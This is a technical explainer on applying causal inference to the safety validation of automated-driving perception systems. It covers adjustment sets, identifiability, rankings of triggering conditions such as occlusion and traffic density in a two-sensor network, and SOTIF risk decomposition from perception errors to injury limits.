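To find the effect of occlusion on misses, engineers must adjust for traffic density, which influences both. But road type and rain both influence traffic density. Among roads with equally dense traffic, rain is more likely on those that are usually quiet, because something other than road type must explain the traffic there. Adjusting for density therefore makes road type correlate with rain, which creates a non-causal correlation between occlusion and misses. Adjusting for either road type or rain as well removes this correlation, so engineers can choose whichever is easier to record.

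An effect is identifiable if the graph and the probabilities of the measured variables determine it uniquely. Without weather labels, the effect of luminance in the earlier example is not identifiable. The recordings would show 4.76% misses in bright scenes whether or not weather was a confounder, but setting luminance to high would actually produce 4.76% misses if it was not and 5.85% if it was. A larger data set would not distinguish the two cases. Koopmann and colleagues note that measuring all direct causes of the variable being set is enough to identify its effect if the unmodelled influences on different variables are independent, though another set of variables may be easier to measure.

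All suitable adjustment sets must give the same estimate of the effect, apart from random error. Koopmann and colleagues suggest checking simulators this way, because a simulator probably has a validity problem if the estimates differ. In real traffic data, such a difference would be a reason to doubt the causal graph.

Estimating even an identifiable effect may require a lot of data. In the example, bright scenes in snow make up 1% of all scenes, but the formula gives them a weight of 10%. With 10,000 independent labelled scenes, the estimated difference between high and medium luminance would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.2 percentage points, but the difference is only 0.75 points. Engineers would need about 50,000 scenes for an 80% chance of detecting it.

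### What engineers must measure for low friction

Koopmann and colleagues apply the back-door condition to their graph for reduced friction between tyres and road. The graph has about 40 variables, from humidity to vehicle mass. They used a program to search it for an adjustment set that excluded the criticality metric and its direct components. The search needs no data because it depends only on the graph's arrows, and it returned a set of nine variables.

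| Where the data come from | Variables |
|---|---|
| Sensors in the vehicle | Tyre temperature, tyre pressure |
| Planner | Planned steering, planned acceleration |
| Electronic stability control | Wheel slip, slip angle |
| Markings on the tyre | Tyre type, wet-grip class |
| Satellite navigation | Speed |

Engineers also have to measure friction, which they can approximate from vehicle sensors, and the metric, which they calculate from the acceleration the driving task requires and the acceleration available.

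Adjusting for the nine variables blocks the paths through which the weather could confound the result, so the list omits rain, ice and air temperature, although all of them affect friction. If a car drives more slowly in rain, for example, adjusting for speed and planned acceleration removes the resulting confounding. A test fleet can therefore estimate the effect of low friction without measuring the depth of water on the road.

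The result depends on the arrows in the causal graph being correct. None of the nine variables can be an effect of friction, and wheel slip might be one. Friction depends on how much a wheel slips, but wheels also slip more on a slippery road. The same problem arises if the planner estimates friction and slows the car in response, because speed is now an effect of friction. Engineers would then have to index the variables by time.

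Friction is also difficult to measure. *Exploring pavement friction variability factors using ensemble trees and causal inference*, a study of road friction data, found that readings vary with temperature, road maintenance and the speed of the measurement. An error that depends on speed is a problem here because speed is also in the adjustment set. The approach also needs a lot of data, since nine variables and friction have 1,024 combinations even with only two states each. Koopmann and colleagues had not yet filled their graph with data, so there is no estimated effect with which to test the approach.

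### Why engineers can rarely experiment on public roads

A randomised controlled trial would avoid most of this work. Researchers assign the cause at random, as when a medical trial assigns patients to a drug or a placebo. This makes the cause independent of any confounder, including those nobody has thought of.

Koopmann and colleagues explain why experiments are rarely possible in traffic. An experiment on a public road can kill people, so they consider it justifiable only if researchers are reasonably certain that it will not increase the danger. That rules out experiments on most triggering conditions, since their purpose would be to find out how much danger the conditions add. Participants would also have to give informed consent, which researchers can hardly obtain from every driver, cyclist and pedestrian who might pass.

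Each intervention also needs its own trial. A trial on friction, for example, would not show whether it is better to intervene on tyre pressure or on speed. With a causal graph, engineers can calculate the effects of many interventions from one data set.

### Unmeasured confounders

The main objection to such calculations is that adjustment removes only the confounding from variables that engineers have measured. In the luminance example, bright scenes might contain more midday traffic, which would hide more cyclists. If nobody recorded the traffic, adjusting for weather would leave this bias in the result, and it may not be detectable from the data.

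Some unmeasured causes do not bias the estimated effect. For example, the season may affect luminance through the height of the sun but affect missed detections only through the weather. Adjusting for weather then blocks the path, so engineers do not need to record the season. But to know this, they must have thought of the season and placed it correctly in the causal graph.

Engineers can remove confounders by experimenting in a simulator, where they can set every condition at random. Neurohr ran 900 simulated encounters between a car and a cyclist in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and drew the conditions from fixed ranges. Heavy rain had practically no effect on how hard the car needed to brake. Neurohr attributes this to CARLA, which did not implement the effect of rain, and concludes that the simulation failed on this point. Randomisation cannot make up for a mechanism that the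 simulator lacks. Drenkow uses artificial images, rendered from causal models that combine several imaging conditions, and chooses the adjustment set using the back-door condition.

Tests on a closed track use real sensors and real light, and they work well for large effects. About 100 approaches under each condition give an 80% chance of distinguishing a miss rate of 10% from one of 1%. Distinguishing 5.10% from 5.85% with the same chance would take about 14,000 under each. A track also lacks most of the traffic and surroundings of a real road. Koopmann and colleagues accept results from tracks and simulators only with evidence that interventions there have the same effects as in real traffic. They mention combining a real prototype with simulated surroundings as a possible step towards this.

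Statistical methods can sometimes work around a variable that nobody recorded. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (Foster, Hierons, Shin and colleagues, 2025) used instrumental variables, among other methods, to test three requirements in CARLA, and obtained reliable results although the data lacked some relevant variables. An instrumental variable influences the cause, affects the outcome only through the cause, and shares no confounder with the outcome. On the road, a suitable instrument is hard to find. A fleet could assign exposure settings to its cameras at random and use them as an instrument for image brightness. But a longer exposure also blurs the image, so the setting would affect missed detections through blur as well as brightness, and would not be a valid instrument.

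Other tests check how stable an estimate is. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) learned causal graphs for 200 driving scenarios and ran refutation tests on the estimated effects with DoWhy, a software toolbox from Microsoft. A common refutation test adds a random variable as an extra confounder and checks that the estimate hardly changes. This can expose an unstable calculation, but not a missing confounder. In the luminance example without weather labels, the misleading 4.76% would pass because the random variable is unrelated to the weather.

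Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to overturn the result. In the simplest version, the bias equals the confounder's effect on the miss rate multiplied by the difference in how often it occurs between the two groups being compared. Setting luminance to high instead of medium raises the miss rate by 0.75 percentage points. Midday traffic could explain all of this increase if it raised the miss rate by 3 points and, in the same weather, were 25 percentage points more common in bright scenes than in medium ones. A confounder that makes cyclists easier to see and is more common in bright scenes, such as an open road, would hide some of the harm of high luminance, so the true harm would be greater than 0.75 points.

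The calculation gives only a threshold, and several weaker confounders can add up to the same bias. If engineers suspect a particular confounder, they can label it in a small sample of scenes. With 200 scenes at each level of luminance, they could detect a difference of 25 percentage points in how often it occurs. For a confounder that nobody suspects, they have to judge whether anything so strong could have escaped their notice.

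## Ranking triggering conditions by their effect

A hazard analysis can identify dozens of possible triggering conditions, so engineers have to decide which to work on first. *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Koopmann et al.) uses the size of the causal effect as a filter. If a phenomenon has too little effect on criticality, for example because an earlier correlation was spurious, the analysts stop examining it. Ranking the remaining conditions is harder because several reasonable measures can produce different rankings. For example, black ice is very dangerous but rare in most places, while dusk comes every day but may be only a little harder for a camera than daylight. Which ranks higher depends on whether the measure accounts for frequency.

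### The two-sensor network

Gansch and colleagues compare several measures on their two-sensor perception system, the source of some figures in earlier sections. Both sensors look for the same objects, and a fusion step combines their results. Size and traffic density influence whether an object is occluded. Size and occlusion influence the first sensor, while traffic density and distance influence the second. Traffic density therefore affects the second sensor directly and the first through occlusion.

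Of all objects, 20% are small, 40% normal-sized and 40% large, and 30% are far away. About 10% are largely hidden, 45% partly hidden and 45% fully visible. Traffic density is high for 40% of objects, average for 30% and low for 30%. The first sensor misses the following shares of objects.

| Object size | Largely hidden | Partly hidden | Fully visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4.95% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
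| Normal | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Large | 2.5% | 1.0% | 0.25% |

The second sensor has its own table.

| Traffic density | Far object | Close object |
|---|---|---|
| High | 6.4% | 0.8% |
| Average | 0.56% | 0.4% |
| Low | 0.24% | 0.32% |

The probability that the system misses an object is 95% if both sensors miss it, 0.01% if only one does, and zero if both detect it.

These entries are enough to calculate how traffic density affects the system. In dense traffic, the second sensor misses 0.3 × 6.4% + 0.7 × 0.8% = 2.48% of objects. The first sensor also does slightly worse, because 15.4% of objects are largely hidden in dense traffic and only 5.4% in light traffic. At any given traffic density, the errors of the two sensors are independent in this network. With miss rates p₁ and p₂, the probability that the system misses an object is therefore:

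0.95 p₁p₂ + 0.0001 [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)]

| Traffic density | First sensor misses | Second sensor misses | System misses per 10,000 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.63% | 2.48% | 3.87 |
| Average | 1.47% | 0.45% | 0.64 |
| Low | 1.37% | 0.30% | 0.40 |

Weighted by how often each traffic density occurs, the system misses 1.86 of 10,000 objects.

### Five measures

Each measure below describes a different aspect of a condition X. F is the event that the system misses an object; x is the state of interest, such as high traffic density; and r is a reference state that represents normal conditions, such as low density.

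- **Birnbaum importance**, ∂P(F) / ∂P(X = x): how strongly does the probability of a miss respond if the condition becomes slightly more frequent?
- **Risk reduction worth**, P(F) / P(F | X = r): how many times higher is the overall miss rate than the rate observed in the reference state?
- **Average causal effect**, P(F | do(X = x)) − P(F | do(X = r)): how much does the condition add to the probability of a miss?
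- **Relative causal effect**, P(F | do(X = x)) / P(F | do(X = r)): by what factor does the condition multiply that probability?
- **Interventional risk reduction worth**, P(F) / P(F | do(X = r)): by what factor would misses fall if the reference state always applied?

Birnbaum importance and risk reduction worth come from fault tree analysis. The average and relative causal effects are standard in causal inference, and Gansch and colleagues add the interventional version of risk reduction worth. The two causal effects measure how harmful a condition is when it occurs, however often it occurs. Both versions of risk reduction worth also depend on frequency, so a condition that is harmful but very rare scores close to 1.

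Engineers can also calculate causal effects on an outcome that is not a probability, using its average value. Neurohr did this for the simulated encounters with a cyclist, where the outcome was the deceleration the car needed. Occlusion by parked cars raised it by 2.01 m/s² on average, a factor of 1.82, which implies an increase from about 2.5 to 4.5 m/s². Low light raised it by 0.85 m/s² compared with bright light, a factor of 1.28. Heavy rain had a factor of 0.99, but the simulator did not implement its effect, so a low rank can also reflect a missing mechanism. Relative effects are comparable only for the same outcome, so a factor of 1.82 for deceleration does not mean that occlusion matters less there than in a network where it multiplies misses by 4.

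### Results for the four conditions

The next table gives the published relative effects and both published versions of risk reduction worth. The average effects are calculated from the probability tables.

| Condition and reference state | Average effect, misses per 10,000 | Relative effect | Risk reduction worth | Interventional risk reduction worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High traffic density (low) | 3.47 | 9.64 | 4.64 | 4.64 |
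| Far object (close) | 3.52 | 5.36 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Largely hidden (fully visible) | 2.78 | 3.95 | 2.49 | 1.97 |
| Small object (normal) | 2.72 | 2.66 | 1.14 | 1.14 |

Dense traffic has by far the largest relative effect, but distance has a slightly larger average effect. The system misses 0.40 of every 10,000 objects in light traffic and 0.81 of every 10,000 close objects, so a similar increase in the miss rate is a much larger multiple of the light-traffic rate. An engineer who cares about the number of missed objects would treat the two conditions as about equally harmful when they occur.

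The two versions of risk reduction worth differ only for occlusion. If an intervention made every object fully visible and left size and traffic as they are, the system would miss 0.94 of every 10,000 objects, a cut of 49%. Among objects observed to be fully visible, it misses 0.75 of every 10,000, which would imply a cut of 60%. That overstates the effect because fully visible objects are also less often small and less often in dense traffic, which makes them easier to detect. The other three conditions have no causes in the graph, so observing them and setting them give the same result.

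Low traffic density everywhere would prevent 78% of the misses, and having only close objects would prevent 57%. These reductions add up to more than 100% because many misses require both dense traffic and distant objects, so either change would prevent them.

### How the fault-tree ranking differs

Gansch and colleagues also model the system as a fault tree, in which each condition is either present or absent and all conditions are independent. An insufficiency of the first sensor becomes active if the object is small *or* largely hidden, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%. The sensor then misses 5% of objects. An insufficiency of the second sensor becomes active if traffic is dense *and* the object is far away, with a probability of 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%, and the sensor then misses 7%. The system fails only if both sensors do:

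(0.28 × 0.05) × (0.12 × 0.07) = 0.0001176

This is about 1.18 misses per 10,000 objects, compared with 1.86 in the network. Gansch and colleagues calculate the two classical measures for both models, merging all states other than the harmful one into a single reference state.

| Condition | Birnbaum, fault tree (per 10,000) | Birnbaum, network (per 10,000) | Risk reduction worth, fault tree | Risk reduction worth, network |
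|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small object | 3.78 | 3.12 | 2.8 | 1.50 |
| Largely hidden | 3.36 | 4.39 | 1.4 | 1.33 |
| High traffic density | 2.94 | 3.35 | ∞ | 3.59 |
| Far object | 3.92 | 3.52 | ∞ | 2.31 |

The infinite values come from the fault tree's AND gate. Without dense traffic, the second sensor in the tree never misses anything, so the system never fails. The same is true without distant objects, so the tree cannot rank these two conditions against each other. In the network, the second sensor still misses a few objects in light traffic, and dense traffic ranks clearly above distance.

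Occlusion ranks third by Birnbaum importance in the fault tree but first in the network, because the measure compares observed cases and so includes some of the effect of dense traffic. The system misses 5.81 of 10,000 largely hidden objects and 1.42 of 10,000 others, a difference of 4.39. However, about 62% of the largely hidden objects are in dense traffic, compared with 40% of all objects, and dense traffic impairs the second sensor whether or not anything is hidden. If engineers calculate the same difference for interventions, it falls to about 2.2, the smallest of the four conditions. Using the fault-tree formula unchanged in the network would therefore rank occlusion first instead of last. This problem does not arise in a fault tree, because its basic events are independent.

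### How the reference state changes the ranking

Some values differ between the last two tables even though both describe the same network. High traffic density has a risk reduction worth of 4.64 compared with low density, but 3.59 compared with low and average density combined. Traffic density keeps the same rank in both cases, but the choice of reference state reverses the order of size and occlusion. With a single reference state for each condition, occlusion has an interventional risk reduction worth of 1.97 and size has 1.14. If the reference state is the absence of the harmful state, occlusion falls to 1.20 and size rises to 1.50.

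Both results are correct, but they answer different questions. Making every object fully visible helps with the 10% of objects that are largely hidden and the 45% that are partly hidden, while removing only heavy occlusion leaves the partly hidden objects unchanged. Giving every object a normal size makes small objects easier to detect but large ones harder, which cancels much of the benefit.

Large objects are an equally defensible reference for size, because the first sensor detects them best. With this reference, the probability tables give a relative effect of 5.2 instead of 2.66 for small objects, and an interventional risk reduction worth of 2.2 instead of 1.14 for size. Size would move from last place to third by both measures, ahead of occlusion and only just behind distance.

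Engineers therefore need to state the reference with every ranking. The normal state is fairly obvious for occlusion and distance, but engineers have to choose one for size or traffic density. They should do so before they see the results, since otherwise they could pick a reference that ranks an inconvenient condition lower.

### Pairs of conditions

Ranking conditions one at a time can hide a dangerous combination, so Gansch and colleagues also set two conditions at once and compare the result with the case where both are in their reference states. Heavy occlusion in dense traffic has the largest effect of any pair, with about 32 times as many misses as full visibility in light traffic.

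Most of this comes from the two sensors backing each other up. Heavy occlusion raises the first sensor's miss rate about fourfold, from 0.8% to 3.19%, and dense traffic raises the second sensor's about eightfold, from 0.30% to 2.48%. Since the system usually fails only if both sensors do, the two factors multiply.

The effects of conditions on the same sensor can nearly add rather than multiply. Heavy occlusion multiplies system misses by 5.90 for a normal-sized object, and small size multiplies them by 4.92 for a fully visible object. Together, the two conditions multiply misses by 9.72, compared with 29 if their factors multiplied. This happens because each condition raises the first sensor's miss rate by a few percentage points and the second sensor still finds most of the objects.

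The pair of dense traffic and distance has the third-highest factor, 23, although it acts mainly on the second sensor. This is an exception to Gansch and colleagues' conclusion that pairs acting on a single sensor rank relatively low. The second sensor detects close objects in dense traffic and distant objects in light traffic fairly well. Its miss rate rises from 0.32% to 6.4% only when dense traffic and distance occur together. Engineers therefore need the sensor's probability table as well as the arrows in the causal model to tell whether a pair is dangerous.

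Frequency matters for pairs too. Largely hidden objects in dense traffic make up 6% of all objects and 28% of the system's misses. Distant objects in dense traffic make up 12% of objects and 64% of misses. The second pair has a smaller relative effect but accounts for more than twice as many misses. (Some objects belong to both groups, so the shares overlap.)

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of conditions. The roughly 40 triggering conditions that Conrad and Schildbach compiled form about 780 pairs, most with several combinations of states. A network can calculate an effect for each combination, including those that hardly ever occur in the recordings. But where two conditions affect the same sensor, the sensor's table needs an entry for each combination of their states, and some of these entries may be based on very few cases.

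### Effects along a single path

Dense traffic makes the system miss more objects, but engineers cannot tell from the total effect which sensor to improve. A path-specific effect isolates the effect along one path through the graph. To calculate it, engineers set traffic density to high for that path and to low for all others, then compare the result with low density everywhere.

The next table does this for the two paths from traffic density to the system's misses. The path through occlusion affects only the first sensor.

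| Density for occlusion | Density for second sensor | First sensor misses | Second sensor misses | System misses per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 1.37% | 0.30% | 0.40 |
| High | Low | 1.63% | 0.30% | 0.48 |
| Low | High | 1.37% | 2.48% | 3.27 |
| High | High | 1.63% | 2.48% | 3.87 |

Dense traffic has a total effect of 3.47 additional misses per 10,000. The path through the second sensor alone produces 82% of this increase, and the path through occlusion alone produces 2%. An engineer should therefore start with the second sensor to make the system cope better with dense traffic.

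The two shares add up to 84% rather than 100% because the paths interact. Dense traffic causes the first sensor to miss an additional 0.26% of objects. The second sensor finds nearly all of these if it performs as it does in light traffic, but in dense traffic it misses about eight times as many of them, so the same additional errors do much more harm. The remaining 16% (15% before rounding) arises only when dense traffic affects both sensors.

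*Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (Shpitser, 2012) defines path effects that always add up to the total effect. The method measures the effect of one path from the normal state, then the effect of the remaining paths with the first already active. Each path's share depends on which path comes first. If engineers begin with the second sensor, it accounts for 82% of the total and occlusion for 18%. If they begin with occlusion, it accounts for 2% and the second sensor for 98%. The second sensor is the more important path in either order.

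*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2021) uses the same kind of calculation to separate a country's direct effect on the share of COVID-19 cases that ended in death from its effect through patients' ages. It also measures both effects from a common baseline, as Gansch and colleagues do, so their shares of the total effect need not add up to 100% either.

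Path-specific effects can also reveal a condition that a ranking by total effect would miss. Shpitser points out that a strong direct effect and an equally strong opposite effect through another variable can leave almost no total effect. Heavy rain could have little total effect on risk if the car slows down enough to offset the lower friction. Analysts who discard every condition with a small total effect might discard rain and later remove the speed reduction that made it harmless.

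Calculating these effects requires stronger assumptions than calculating a total effect. No experiment can put an object in dense traffic for one sensor and in light traffic for the other, so the question is counterfactual. The answer depends on how outcomes in different hypothetical situations are assumed to relate to each other, and Shpitser notes that this assumption is untestable. Gansch and colleagues add that, if there are no unmeasured confounders, engineers can calculate the effect of a path from data as long as no path outside the selected set starts with the same arrow as one inside it. The two paths in the example meet this condition because they begin with different arrows. If occlusion also affected the second sensor, selecting only the path from traffic density through occlusion to the first sensor would violate the condition, because the path through occlusion to the second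 sensor would start with the same arrow.

### Why a common condition can look important

Another way to rank conditions is to assume a failure has happened and calculate how likely each condition was to be present. In a master's thesis at the University of Ottawa, *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Dai (2025) applies this method to object detection. Dai converts a fault tree into a Bayesian network, adds arrows from weather and occlusion to missed objects, and sets the outcome to "detection failure". The starting probabilities come from the literature, expert judgement, and tests of a lidar-based detector on KITTI, a public driving data set.

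In the network, the probability of occlusion given a failure is 58.72%, and that of adverse weather is 45.76%. Dai calls these two the most significant contributors, but both are also common before a failure is observed. The last column of the table below shows how many times as likely a failure is with each condition as without it. This factor is the odds of the condition given a failure divided by its odds before a failure is observed.

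| Condition | Probability before | Probability after a failure | Failure rate with the condition relative to without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 49.50% | 58.72% | 1.45 |
| Adverse weather | 37.78% | 45.76% | 1.39 |
| Limits of the sensor fusion algorithm | 18.02% | 23.89% | 1.43 |

All three conditions raise the failure rate by almost the same factor. Their probabilities after a failure differ so much mainly because some are more common than others. A condition that had no effect but was present 80% of the time would also be present in 80% of failures, and would rank first.

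A ranking can reasonably take frequency into account, but this measure overstates how much engineers could gain by removing a condition. If the relationships in Dai's network are causal and unconfounded, removing occlusion would prevent about 18% of failures, not 59%. Removing adverse weather would prevent 13%, and removing the limits of the fusion algorithm would prevent 7%. The order of the three conditions is the same under both measures here, but it could differ in other cases.

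In the two-sensor network, for example, heavy occlusion makes a miss about four times as likely, while close objects are missed at about a fifth of the rate of distant ones. Ranking these conditions by their share of misses would make them seem almost equally important, since 31% of the missed objects are largely hidden and 30% are close to the car. Close objects account for that many misses only because they make up 70% of all objects.

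The ranking is also sensitive to the starting probabilities, and Dai notes that some of them depend on the judgement of particular experts. If an expert had estimated that occlusion is present 30% of the time instead of 49.5%, with the same effect on the detector, the probability of occlusion after a failure would be 38%, below that of adverse weather. An investigator who knows only that a detection failed can still use this measure to decide which condition to check for first, but it does not estimate what would happen if engineers removed that condition.

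### How stable the ranking is

All the rankings for the two-sensor network come from constructed data. In light traffic, the second sensor misses fewer distant objects than close ones, which would be surprising in a real sensor. The network can therefore show how the measures differ, but it is not evidence that dense traffic is the most harmful condition for real perception systems.

The ranking also depends heavily on a few numbers, and changing a single entry in one probability table can reorder the conditions. If the second sensor missed 3.2% of distant objects in dense traffic instead of 6.4%, the relative effect of dense traffic would fall from 9.64 to 5.9, and that of distance would fall from 5.36 to 2.9, below the 3.95 for heavy occlusion.

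With real data, the miss rate in the reference state would be particularly hard to estimate, because misses are rarest when conditions are good. If 10,000 labelled objects followed this network's probabilities, about 3,000 would be in light traffic, and the second sensor would miss only nine of them. In dense traffic, it would miss about 99 of 4,000. The true ratio of the miss rates is 8.4, but with so few misses in light traffic, an estimate could easily be half or twice as large. Gansch and colleagues list the large amount of data needed for rare events as a challenge.

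The whole system would miss only about two of the 10,000 objects, far too few to rank triggering conditions by counting misses. The network can rank them from the same recordings because it combines the miss rates of the individual sensors and assumes that their errors are independent at each traffic density. An unmodelled condition that impaired both sensors, such as heavy rain, would violate that assumption and would not appear in the ranking.

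## From perception errors to risk at the level of the vehicle

The two-sensor network ranks conditions by how many objects the system misses, but most missed objects do no harm. Missing a car parked on the far side of the road may have no effect on the journey, while failing to detect a cyclist crossing ahead for two seconds can be fatal. The danger depends on where the object is, how fast the automated vehicle is moving and who else is nearby.

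*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) estimates what share of perception errors are harmless. It takes the output of several perception systems on nuScenes, a public data set of recorded drives, and grades each error by the braking or steering effort it could require. Between 70% and 84% of the missed objects fell into the safe range, as did 76% to 93% of the ghost objects. Some of the remaining errors are also harmless, because the method considers how far objects could move but not which lane they are in, so it can treat an oncoming car in its own lane as an emergency.

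The effect of a given error rate on safety also depends on where the vehicle is and how fast it is driving. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models a vehicle that meets road hazards while its perception sometimes fails. With a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, failures reduced safety more on open stretches than at intersections when the vehicle drove fast, but more at intersections when it drove slowly.

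### The probability of harm

To get from an error to a risk, engineers multiply probabilities along the chain in ISO 21448. Let T be the triggering condition, B the hazardous behaviour, E the hazardous event and H the harm. For a single chain, the probability of harm is:

P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(H | E, B, T)

Perception errors affect the second factor, which depends on how often the condition causes an error and how often that error makes the car behave dangerously. Including a fifth factor, the probability of a given severity once harm occurs, gives the risk as ISO defines it.

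Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, proposed this decomposition after examining the one in an annex of ISO 21448. The annex starts from A, the highest acceptable rate of a harm, and splits it as follows:

A = R × P(E | B) × P(C | E) × P(S | C)

R is the rate of the hazardous behaviour, C means that nobody brings the event under control, and S means an injury of the severity in question. Developers solve the equation for R and substitute it for A in the test formula from the first section. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the criterion allows one injury in 10 million hours and the behaviour is needless braking. A vehicle is close behind in 20% of cases, half of these events get out of control, and a fifth of those injure someone. Needless braking therefore causes an injury 2% of the time, so the car may brake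 needlessly at most once in 200,000 hours. A test at the 5% level then takes about 600,000 hours without needless braking, instead of 30 million hours without an injury.

This saving depends entirely on the 2%, and Putze and colleagues object to how the annex derives such figures. Its notation omits relevant conditions. How badly people get hurt after a loss of control depends on what the car did and where, so the last factor should be P(S | C, E, B). The annex also assumes that developers know the three probabilities from field data, as if they were the same for every system. But a system whose routing favours motorways, or that can drive only behind another vehicle, will be behind a truck more often than other cars. Developers therefore have to validate each probability for their own system or justify an approximation.

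The annex equation also covers only one behaviour and one kind of event, while the same harm can come about in several ways. Putze and colleagues give the example of sheets of ice on the roof of a truck. The automated car may fail to recognise the ice and follow too closely, so that it cannot stop when a sheet falls. Or it may see the ice falling and swerve, then have to break off the manoeuvre because of a vehicle in the next lane, and hit the ice after all. A limit on injuries from falling ice has to cover both chains, so Putze and colleagues add them up:

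P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) P(B | T) P(E | B, T) P(H | E, B, T), summed over all known combinations of T, B and E

The sum is an upper bound because it can count the same event twice. For example, needless braking in rain at night is counted once under rain and once under darkness. This doesn't matter if developers only have to show that the total is below a limit, but it overstates the contribution of overlapping conditions when developers rank them. A causal Bayesian network avoids the problem because "rain at night" is one combination of states with its own probability. The bound holds only if the identified chains include every chain through which the harm occurs. Putze and colleagues leave the question of how developers should obtain the individual probabilities to later research.

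They also criticise the standard's first evaluation of hazards. Developers ask only whether severity and controllability are zero, and ignore exposure, which is how often the car is in a situation where the hazard can cause harm. Under the older ISO 26262, developers grade all three. A hazard that people can "generally" control may still occasionally injure someone, and if developers set many such hazards aside, the small probabilities they leave out can add up.

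### Low sun and dense fog

The later factors can reverse a ranking. In a hypothetical example, a car sometimes brakes hard for an object that does not exist, and a vehicle behind could run into the car.

| | Low sun | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving hours | 5% | 0.2% |
| Hazardous brakings per hour in this condition | 2 in 10,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Probability of a close follower | 0.2 | 0.5 |
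| Probability of harm with a close follower | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| **Hazardous brakings per million hours of driving** | **10** | **4** |
| **Cases of harm per million hours of driving** | **0.2** | **0.6** |

The last two rows are calculated from the others. For low sun, 0.05 × 0.0002 gives 10 brakings per million hours, and multiplying by 0.2 and 0.1 gives 0.2 cases of harm. Low sun causes 2.5 times as many hazardous brakings as fog but a third of the harm, because the example assumes that drivers in fog stay close to the tail lights ahead and see the braking late.

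The same example shows why the conditions missing from the annex equation matter. Across all 14 brakings, a vehicle is close behind in 29%, and 20% of those end in harm. If engineers use these averages for both low sun and fog, the total is still correct at 0.8 cases of harm per million hours. But they would attribute 0.57 of these to low sun and 0.23 to fog, and so work on low sun first when they should start with fog. A causal graph therefore needs arrows from fog to the detector's error, to the close follower and to the harm.

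A perception team would not normally measure two of the inputs, the probability of a close follower and the probability of harm. If both were the same in fog as in low sun, fog would cause only 0.08 cases of harm per million hours, less than half as many as low sun. If fog mostly occurs during the morning rush hour, dense traffic may explain some of the close followers. The rate of harm in fog would still be 0.6, but fog itself would cause less of that harm.

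### From an injury limit to a detection limit

Developers can also run this calculation backwards, from an acceptable rate of injury to the error rate that perception may have. Werling and colleagues do so for each hazardous scenario. For a short scenario, such as another car cutting in, their formula is:

rate of injury = λ × b × c × i

Here λ is the rate at which the scenario occurs, b is the probability that the system behaves hazardously in it, c is the probability of a collision after this behaviour, and i is the probability of an injury after the collision. For a lasting condition such as fog, the share of driving time spent in it replaces λ and an hourly rate of hazardous behaviour replaces b, as in the example above.

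They begin with b = 1, as if the system never reacted. In one scenario, a tree falls between the car and the vehicle ahead in a motorway traffic jam. They estimate that this happens six times per billion hours and causes a severe injury in one case out of ten. The resulting rate of 0.6 severe injuries per billion hours is low enough to accept without any requirement.

A vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane is much more common. In the example, the vehicle ahead steers around it, and the automated car encounters this situation once every 50 hours of driving. If the car never reacted, one encounter in ten would be fatal, which amounts to two fatal accidents per 1,000 hours. The developers allow one fatal accident per billion hours in this scenario. The system may therefore fail in only 5 of 10 million encounters, and the perception system has to be at least that reliable.

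Demonstrating this directly would take about two million encounters without a failure, far more than anyone could stage on a test track. Werling and colleagues therefore propose the arrangement from the first section, in which the car brakes if two of three sensor channels signal it to. They estimate a channel's failure probability as (failures + 1) / (trials + 2). By this formula, about 2,450 encounters in which no channel fails would be enough to support the limit, provided the channels fail independently. The data in the earlier example give a failure probability about 22 times the limit.

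Counting each encounter as a success or a failure is also too crude, since a late detection may still prevent the collision or soften it. Werling and colleagues instead record the distance at which each channel reliably detects the vehicle, and calculate the speed at impact:

v_impact = √(v² − 2ad)

In this formula, v is the car's speed, a is its deceleration (7 m/s²), and d is the distance left to the obstacle when the brakes take hold. At 60 km/h, the car needs 19.8 metres to stop. With 15 metres left, it hits the obstacle at about 30 km/h, and with 10 metres left, at about 42 km/h.

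How badly people get hurt then depends on the vehicles' masses as well as the speed. If the car hits a stationary car of equal mass, its speed changes by half the impact speed, compared with 90% for a stationary truck nine times as heavy. Some systems also have trouble tracking trucks because trucks are long. The type of vehicle can therefore affect both detection and injury, and the annex equation leaves out this kind of dependence.

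Werling and colleagues combine all this in a Bayesian network and draw 100,000 random encounters from it. Someone is severely or fatally injured in 5.6 of every 100,000 encounters, or about 1,120 times in a billion hours. The limit for all scenarios together is 150, the assumed figure for human drivers, so this one scenario exceeds it more than sevenfold. The main reason is the car's speed. At higher speeds all three channels detect the obstacle at a shorter distance, so a vote among them offers little protection, and the car also needs more room to stop. The developers in the example respond by limiting how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane. Werling and colleagues chose their figures to explain the method and warn that this sacrifices some realism, so the figures do not describe the risk of BMW's system.

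### Limits by distance and size of error

*Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives requirements for following other vehicles on motorways. The paper starts from an acceptable risk of 0.68 per million hours, calculated from US accident rates. It also cites 0.15 for German motorways, which would make every requirement about 4.5 times as strict.

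For errors in an object's position or speed, Yu and colleagues limit the severity of a collision instead of its probability, allowing a difference in speed at impact of at most 50 km/h. In their main case, the automated car drives at 130 km/h behind a vehicle travelling at 80 km/h, which then brakes to a stop. The car follows Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe distances, which requires a gap of 109.4 metres. If the true gap is 17 metres shorter than the car assumes and the car brakes at 6 m/s², it is still travelling at about 51 km/h when it reaches the other vehicle. They therefore set the largest acceptable position error at 17 metres.

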